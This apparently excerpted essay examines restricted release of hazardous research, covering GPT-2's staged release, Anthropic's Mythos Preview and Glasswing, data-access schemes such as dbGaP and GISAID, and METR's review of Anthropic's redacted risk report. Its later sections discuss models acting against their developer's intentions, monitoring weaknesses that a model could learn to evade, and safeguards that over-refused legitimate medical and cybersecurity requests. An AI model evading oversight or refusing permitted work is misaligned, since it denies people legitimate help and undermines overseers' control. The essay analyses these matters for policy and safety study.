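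*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds these and sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they could be. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and the rules provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

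These arrangements resolve most of the questions Campbell raised. IBBIS holds the data and its committee decides who can see them, so the authors can't turn away a rival as Arnon did. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee, because punishing someone for breaking a signed agreement doesn't undo the leak.

The scheme opened when the paper came out, so the paper has no data on how well it works. It would help to know how many people apply, how long they wait and whether the committee treats a little-known laboratory in Kenya as fairly as a famous one in Boston. The scheme can't stop a skilled team from designing its own variants with the same public tools, and some DNA companies don't screen their orders at all. But IBBIS can withhold a ready-made collection of designs that would save an attacker a lot of work.

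### Models that never saw the data

Some developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training instead of restricting who can use the model. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an open-weight AI model trained on DNA from species across the tree of life. They had excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from its training data. EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, had also removed viral and toxin data before releasing an open version of its protein model, ESM3, in 2024.

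Evo 2's developers excluded some viruses from its training data and found that it performed poorly on them. This restricts only one ability, and nobody has to apply for access. The training data still covered viruses that infect bacteria, and King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used models from the Evo family to design working ones. Such viruses could one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

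The exclusion also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines or track new variants, because the model has little information about human viruses.

Excluding viruses from a model's training data is also partly reversible. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model improved on related viruses it hadn't seen, although on one practical test it did only slightly better than chance. This suggests that the exclusion makes misuse harder for people without the skill or computing power to retrain a model, but wouldn't stop a well-equipped group.

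Developers can also filter the text that language models learn from. Sharma and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such filtering resisted later tampering better than safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example in a paper from an open archive.

The same weakness affects genome models. Black's team could restore some of what Evo 2 lacked because the sequences of many human viruses are in public databases. Excluding data from training should therefore work best for unpublished data, provided the scientists who produce them also restrict access.

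## How have AI developers held back their own results?

AI developers have released models in stages, kept them on their own servers and limited access to chosen partners. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, but two students released a copy about six months later, and nobody had found much misuse by then. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 probably did more good, because large companies used the time to search their software for flaws. But maintainers of free software received more reports than they could handle.

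### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model, could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text much better than earlier models could. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

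OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions. In May 2019, it decided to release the larger versions in stages. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| 2019 | Size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
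| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, for people building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Its own detector |

OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the delay would give people time to discuss the risks.

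Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior member of OpenAI told him that staff had begun to wonder whether they had made "deep fakes for text". They also wanted to set an example, so that researchers would be used to caution by the time a really dangerous model came along. And they wanted to speak first, because Google had just listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, without dwelling on the risks.

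### What did OpenAI learn between the stages?

OpenAI gave the unreleased versions to researchers at four institutions, who studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

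A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could do the same, but it didn't show that any had done so.

Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

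By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, describes people discussing misuse in online forums, but they seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion. The warning may therefore have attracted people interested in misuse, though apparently none with the skill to carry it out.

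The search for misuse was also weak evidence about how people would misuse the full model, because OpenAI hadn't yet released it. Even a thorough search could easily miss a propagandist who used GPT-2 quietly.

### The students who didn't wait

Staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

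Grover's developers at first kept the largest version of their fake-news model off the internet, but gave it to researchers who emailed to ask for it. The lead author told Shevlane that he would search online for the person's name, and that an educational email address might help. He thought the bigger danger was keeping models from researchers who could build defences against them.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself hardly mattered, but that it was important for AI laboratories to get into the habit of taking their time. Leahy changed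 his mind and did not release his model, which turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, released the weights of their full-size copy of GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the computing, which Google provided free, was worth about $50,000. It argues that many other people could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for detecting text written by large models. Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed technical questions to GPT-2's developers but got no reply, and they never spoke to OpenAI's policy staff.

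Google had a commercial reason to help the students. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's chips, because for a while such models were much easier to train on them than on any other company's. He also said that Google had asked the students to release the model quietly. OpenAI's restriction therefore depended partly on the restraint of Google, which gained from breaking it.

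In September, Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 whose output was easier to control. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, and the senior staff member acknowledged to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

The students also had to rebuild the training data because OpenAI hadn't published its own. Their dataset was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

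### Was it a publicity stunt?

Some critics thought OpenAI was hyping its work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, it had hinted at dangers without backing up the claim. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made it more tempting to copy.

In the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked for a full release. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

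OpenAI wanted attention, as its staff's remarks about symbolism show, but mainly for the question of what to publish. It had no product to sell in February 2019, although it set up a profit-making arm the following month.

The charge that the delay was futile is harder to answer. The delay kept a full-size GPT-2 model off the internet for about six months. In that time researchers measured how convincing its text was and found that they couldn't reliably detect it, but nobody built a defence that needed the extra time. The delay probably prevented little harm, since GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its report that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. Anthropic did something similar with a far more capable model seven years later.

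### Could somebody review the work first?

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, discussed with OpenAI in 2019 how to handle the publication of risky AI research, and published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to be open about the possible harms of their work, laboratories to consider those harms early in a project and praise staff who raised them, and conferences to review risky papers in a separate process. The recommendations were voluntary and left others to decide which results to withhold.

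In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. It rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds, after advice from ethics reviewers. Rejection by a conference or journal doesn't keep a paper secret if the paper is already on arXiv.

AI researchers seem to like the idea of review. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or another top conference. The survey ran in September and October 2019, between the last two stages of GPT-2's release. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

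In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should practise "pre-publication review" (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). But the survey defined this as a norm of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, so they didn't necessarily agree that anyone should be able to stop a paper.

In the same survey, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. So most of these researchers could probably have accepted a paper like GPT-2's, which made the methods public but held back the weights. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, but academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about sharing.

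### Using a model without holding it

OpenAI handled GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently, offering it through an API in June 2020. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement *structured access*, in which people use a model through a service without having a copy of it.

OpenAI had to decide once, for everybody, whether each size of GPT-2 was safe to release. Because it offered GPT-3 through an API, it could decide user by user, for example by accepting a novelist and refusing a spammer. It could also spot misuse, cut people off, and change the rules when people found a way around them. None of these controls work once people have their own copy of the weights.

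Structured access also suits a business, because the developer can charge for every request and rivals can't inspect the model's weights. GPT-2's critics had complained that outsiders couldn't study the larger models. An API solves only part of that problem, because independent researchers can send text to the model but can't examine the weights that produced the answer. The developer also decides who gets an account.

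### Is it safety or a commercial lead?

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. In the report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has also become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former staff, reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making it harder to get approval to publish. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, in 2017. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company doing that now. Another said that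 DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Google's model unfavorably with a rival's.

Outsiders can't read executives' minds, but they can check how a company behaves.

| What to check | Sign of a safety motive | Sign of a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company hide? | Details that would help an attacker | Details that would help a rival |
| Who gets early access? | Whoever can repair the harm, including rivals | Whoever pays most |
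| When does the restriction end? | When a repair or safeguard is ready | When a rival releases something similar |
| What happens to embarrassing results? | The company publishes them if they are harmless | The company holds them back too |
| Can outsiders check the danger? | Independent testers can use the model and publish what they find | Everyone has to take the company's word |

The GPT-4 Technical Report does badly on the first test. The parameter count it withheld wouldn't help anyone write a phishing email, but it would help a competitor plan its next model. Blocking a paper about a model's poor performance fails the fourth test, unless the paper also explained how to exploit the weakness. A fixed six-month delay with nobody to warn doesn't resemble coordinated disclosure, because no defender is using the time to prepare.

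The third test can be misleading. Even a company that cares only about safety might release its model once a rival has released an equivalent one, because withholding it would no longer protect anyone. OpenAI's last GPT-2 release is an example.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later weakened HAWK, but didn't plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

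Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it tried to give defenders a head start. It shared the model with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and said it would report publicly within 90 days.

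Anthropic kept most of the flaws secret until somebody had fixed them. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document without revealing what the document says. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the company had them in April. This lets a discoverer prove that it knew about a flaw by a certain date without telling attackers anything useful.

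Project Glasswing does fairly well on the tests of motive. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, both got the model early. But partners would have to pay once the free use ran out, and calling any model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* noted that some people suspected the caution was partly marketing.

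Anthropic also chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested leaving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Testers might then worry less about losing access if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic went ahead without an independent body, though it wrote that one might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

### Who could the partners warn?

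Giving 50 organisations a head start helps everyone else only if those organisations fix software that other people use, or tell others what they found. At first, their agreements with Anthropic hindered that sharing. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, wrote to the company that its terms stopped partners from sharing the flaws they discovered. He said a large hospital, for example, should be able to warn smaller hospitals that rely on similar software.

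Anthropic changed Project Glasswing's terms in May, about six weeks after the launch, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the change let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and security teams at other companies, as long as they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Anthropic told reporters that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the start.

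That is believable, since no company wants its unrepaired flaws in the news. But the secrecy then protected the partners' reputations as well as their customers. If two hospitals ran the same faulty program and only one was a partner, the other had to wait for a fix without knowing it needed one. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

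### More flaws than anyone could fix

In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model two versions earlier.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much harder to repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that, as of 22 May, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high- or critical-severity across more than 1,000 such projects. Security experts had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had rated them.

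By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs, but the number of repairs was still low in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported, so about 4% were fixed. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw, so they don't show that repairs slowed, but Anthropic was reporting flaws faster than they were being fixed.

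Coordinated disclosure is difficult when a volunteer has hundreds of reports to work through. Anthropic's policy follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But the volunteer can't work faster because there is a deadline, so publishing on time would expose users to attacks on unpatched flaws, and waiting would leave more undisclosed flaws for somebody else to rediscover.

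Restricting the model helped companies with large security teams most. A small open-source project would probably have benefited more from money and people to write patches than from another list of flaws.

### Did outsiders agree that Mythos was dangerous?

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its results, so the public didn't have to rely only on Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up over earlier ones, especially on simulated multi-stage attacks. But the institute couldn't tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

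In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It distinguished finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, but several of their comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

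Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Major organisations recorded far more flaws after the launch, but spending on the search had also risen, and older models might have found many of them for the same money. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg, who leads curl, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

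So the claimed danger was mostly real, but it came more from the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks than from its ability to find them. This supports restricting the model, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw to use it, while a defender can often fix it without a working attack.

Outside developers disagreed about how far to trust Anthropic. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who suspected the claims were overhyped, because Anthropic was promoting a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The programmer Simon Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

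### Nine weeks later

Anthropic restricted models of this class only briefly. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the model as in the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Outsiders couldn't easily check what had improved in the 18 days between the two statements.

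If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, models following the earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November. Anthropic therefore gave the public a comparable model well before rivals could be expected to, but with its most dangerous uses blocked. Whether the early partners kept a useful advantage after June depends on how well those blocks worked. The nine weeks gave a company like Mozilla enough time to find and fix hundreds of flaws, but were too short for most of the open-source repairs.

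Customers also complained that the safeguards made Fable refuse legitimate requests. According to Axios, Anthropic released updated models in September and said their safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to loosen the safeguards. But blocking harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a virus, doesn't protect anyone. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after it, and how many harmless ones the filter stopped.

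In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for the level that suits their work. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the level called Specialized Access. The new system is closer to the tiered access that IBBIS runs for protein data, except that the company selling the model also judges the applications.

OpenAI chose a similar compromise for Astra. When it announced limits on the model's cyber abilities in September, it said that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale and warned that its safeguards might interrupt innocent work. The limits could drive away customers while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, which is some evidence that it took the risk seriously.

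A later test by the AI Security Institute supports OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, so the test shows the capabilities available to the trusted testers, but not how easily an ordinary customer could get around the limits.

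## Which benefits of openness survive restricted release?

Credit survives most restrictions, as long as authors can prove when they had the result. Public accountability is much harder to preserve, and so is the chance for a stranger with a new idea to build on the work. A delay usually keeps more of these benefits than redaction, tiered access or full withholding, provided it stays short.

### Six benefits under four restrictions

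In the table, a short delay means that everyone gets everything after a few months, and redaction means that nobody gets the redacted details. "E" marks a cell backed by at least one study or real case, and "R" marks a cell that rests on reasoning alone.

| Benefit | Short delay | Redaction | Tiered access | Full withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Lost for a few months (E) | Kept for the finding, lost for the details (R) | Slowed by weeks of paperwork (E) | Lost (E) |
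| Reach | Kept, but later (R) | Kept for general readers (R) | Lost for people who can't qualify (E) | Lost (E) |
| Credit | Kept if someone records the date (E) | Mostly kept (E) | Kept if the terms protect it (E) | At risk from rediscovery (E) |
| Error checking | Postponed, unless reviewers start early (E) | Badly weakened (E) | Partly kept (E) | Left to insiders (R) |
| Building on earlier work | Little lost (R) | Lost where others need the details (R) | Kept for established users, weaker for newcomers (E) | Lost for years (E) |
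| Accountability | Kept if the date holds (R) | Weak, since outsiders can't check the grounds (E) | Depends on what reviewers may publish (E) | Lost (R) |

Sixteen of the 24 cells have some evidence, but it is often a single case, and several of the cases concern mice, patents or flu. Nobody has compared the four restrictions on similar AI results.

Redaction and tiered access hurt different readers. Most of the extra readers in the physiology trial would probably be content with a paper that left out a few technical steps, but few would apply to see them. A specialist who wants to repeat the experiment can apply, but a redacted paper is no use to her if nobody holds the missing steps.

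Redaction hinders error checking for the same reason, as it did in the false alarm about botulinum toxin. Delaying publication does less harm, because chosen experts can start checking immediately, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group did with Anthropic's lattice papers.

The wartime patents provide the best evidence on full withholding, and the DuPont mice provide the best evidence on tiered access. Two big scientific databases have run tiered access for much longer than any AI company, and their records add to the evidence on how it works.

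### dbGaP: a committee for every request

Since 2007, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has controlled access to human genetic data through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links people's DNA to information about their health. The danger is a loss of privacy, which is less frightening than a new virus, but an archive of dangerous methods would need much of the same system for controlling access.

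Anyone can read a description of each study. To get data on individuals, a senior researcher must describe the planned project, and an official at the researcher's university must sign the application and accept responsibility for keeping the data secure. A committee of NIH staff then checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. People who gave blood for diabetes research may not have agreed to anything else. A decision usually takes a few weeks, and researchers have to renew their access every year. The student who found the router flaw couldn't apply herself, so her supervisor would have to.

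Paltoo and colleagues (2014), in *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions*, counted 2,221 investigators with access to data from 304 studies in the database, and 924 resulting publications. Restricted access can therefore still support a good deal of research, though nobody knows how many papers the same data would have produced without the restrictions.

Some of the disputes have been over what the committees refuse. James Lee, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, complained in *City Journal* in 2022 that the NIH was denying data to researchers who wanted to study the genetics of intelligence. Defenders of such limits can argue that participants may not want their DNA used that way. The NIH found that a professor at Cleveland State University had broken its rules by using dbGaP data for work on race and intelligence. It cut off his access, but only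 after the research had appeared.

Other disputes are about who may apply for access. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries from its controlled databases. A cancer researcher in Shanghai lost access because of where their institution was located, regardless of what they were studying.

The NIH also shows that a precaution can last ten years even at an agency that wants people to use its data. In 2008, scientists found a way to tell whether a known person had taken part in a study from its summary statistics alone, so the NIH restricted access to those summaries as well. It reopened most of them in 2018, after deciding that the risk was low.

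### GISAID: a low gate with one gatekeeper

GISAID, a database of virus sequences, launched in 2008 with a much lower barrier to entry. Users give their real name and accept its terms, which require them to credit the laboratory that supplied a sequence, try to collaborate with it, and not pass the data on. GISAID's own staff decide who gets access. Approval can take days, though some applicants have complained of much longer waits.

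GISAID's terms exist because countries were reluctant to share. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad in 2007, fearing that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. GISAID offered such countries a way to share data quickly without losing credit for it. Chinese scientists used it to share some of the first coronavirus genomes in January 2020, and laboratories in Botswana and South Africa used it in November 2021 to alert the world to the Omicron variant. By 2023, GISAID held more than 15 million coronavirus sequences.

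Without those terms, some of the data would probably never have been shared. In that case, restricting access made science more open than it would otherwise have been. This effect is easy to miss if you compare restricted data only with free data.

But many scientists found the terms a nuisance. In early 2021 hundreds of them called for coronavirus sequences to go into fully open databases, where anyone could combine and republish them.

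A worse dispute came in March 2023. The French biologist Florence Débarre noticed that Chinese scientists had posted sequences on GISAID from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first COVID-19 cases. Débarre and colleagues found genetic material from raccoon dogs in samples that also contained the virus, told the World Health Organization and published a report. GISAID suspended their access, accusing them of breaking the rule on working with contributors. They said they had offered to collaborate, and GISAID later restored their access.

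The contributors had a fair interest in publishing first, and the public had a strong interest in knowing where the pandemic began. The rule that protected credit hindered accountability. The people enforcing it also controlled the data, and the suspended scientists had no independent body to turn to. That spring, *Science* reported that other researchers said they had lost access after falling out with GISAID's leadership.

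### Who had it first?

Credit is much harder to settle without a dated public paper. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model.

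The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since someone can hear about a proof without seeing it. A preprint from August would have documented what Buckmaster and Alpöge had by then, but it couldn't have shown what anyone at OpenAI had heard informally.

An author can get the same protection without publishing by making a sealed, time-stamped commitment. The modern version is a hash, like the ones Anthropic posted for unpatched software flaws. If the secret is short, the author should add a long random string before hashing it, or an attacker could hash likely sentences until one matched.

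Commitments allow a simple kind of cheating. Someone who doesn't know which of 100 router models has a flaw could seal a claim about each and reveal only the correct one. A registry can prevent this by showing how many claims each person has sealed.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. They argue that a laboratory can always release something later but cannot undo a disclosure.

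A restricted result can be released later, but that doesn't recover the time other researchers spent without it. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which had accepted such deposits for centuries. He died that June. The Academy opened the envelope in 2000 and found that he had anticipated important parts of the mathematics of random motion, which Kiyosi Itô had since worked out independently. Doeblin got credit sixty years late, and in the meantime nobody could build on his version.

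### Proving a result without revealing it

A commitment proves that an author had something on a certain date, but not that it was correct. A zero-knowledge proof can show that it was correct without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, who objected to slowing cryptography research in 2026, introduced these proofs in 1985 with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff.

The idea works without a computer. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they're identical. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. So after 20 correct answers your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

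A researcher can use a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a program has an exploitable flaw without revealing how to exploit it. Teams at Galois and Trail of Bits demonstrated this in 2021, working for the US military's research agency. In March 2026 Google researchers attached such a proof to a new estimate of the smallest quantum computer that could break elliptic-curve cryptography, and withheld the design of the attack.

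A proof that a flaw exists, without revealing the flaw, preserves some error checking. A student who found a flaw in a router could use one to convince a manufacturer that didn't believe her. But the proof wouldn't help the manufacturer repair the router or give other researchers anything to build on, because it hides the details from them as well as from attackers. The method also works only for claims precise enough for a computer to check, such as "this input crashes this program." A claim like "our company monitors its AI models well enough" is too vague, so someone has to inspect the monitoring directly.

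### What METR saw that the public didn't

Anthropic produced two versions of its August 2026 risk report, a redacted public one and a fuller internal one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version and published its review in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

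They also changed their minds about the company's monitoring, the systems that watch what its models do and flag suspicious behaviour. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had a decent reason for leaving out specific weaknesses. It wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn from them how to avoid being watched. But the redactions also made the company look safer to the public than to people who had read everything. Even a careful public reader would have come away too confident, and had no way of knowing it until Jurkovic and colleagues said so.

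Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and a point of method after its feedback. The company later announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential facts and soon used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

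That sounds like a commercial motive, and partly it must be, but there is also a safety argument for it. Wasil and colleagues point out that sharing advances brings more developers close to the frontier, where each feels pressure to cut corners. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted, because Anthropic removed the evidence that would help.

Small differences in wording can also matter, as the descriptions of research speed show. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's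 separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers can easily make redacted reviews more useful by stating whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment warned of the opposite and included a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore trust the *Frontier Risk Report* more than the November assessment, even though they can't see what was redacted from either.

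### Can we trust the reviewers?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a building with some AI company employees, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and an accountant with such ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

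These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has published findings that a friendly reviewer would have left out. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Vetted reviewers caught an error that ordinary readers couldn't have, and this is most of the evidence for "partly kept" in the table.

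In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. If they publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a strict investigator from a lenient one, and companies will be tempted to hire the lenient one. Competitors also learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what is public, because sharing them privately is awkward and legally risky. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November assessment fell far short of this ideal, though METR was open about that.

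The case for secrecy can also rest on secret evidence. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on whether open language models help bioterrorists, checked the citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. It concluded that the best of them rested on Anthropic's statements about data that nobody outside the company could see. The statements may have been right, but anyone who wants to argue against a restriction needs to be able to examine the evidence for it.

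### Dates that somebody will keep

Fixing a release date in advance protects several benefits of openness, because readers know when they'll get the withheld material. The Protein Data Bank, an open archive of the shapes of biological molecules, gives scientists time to publish first by letting them withhold a structure until their paper comes out, but for no more than a year.

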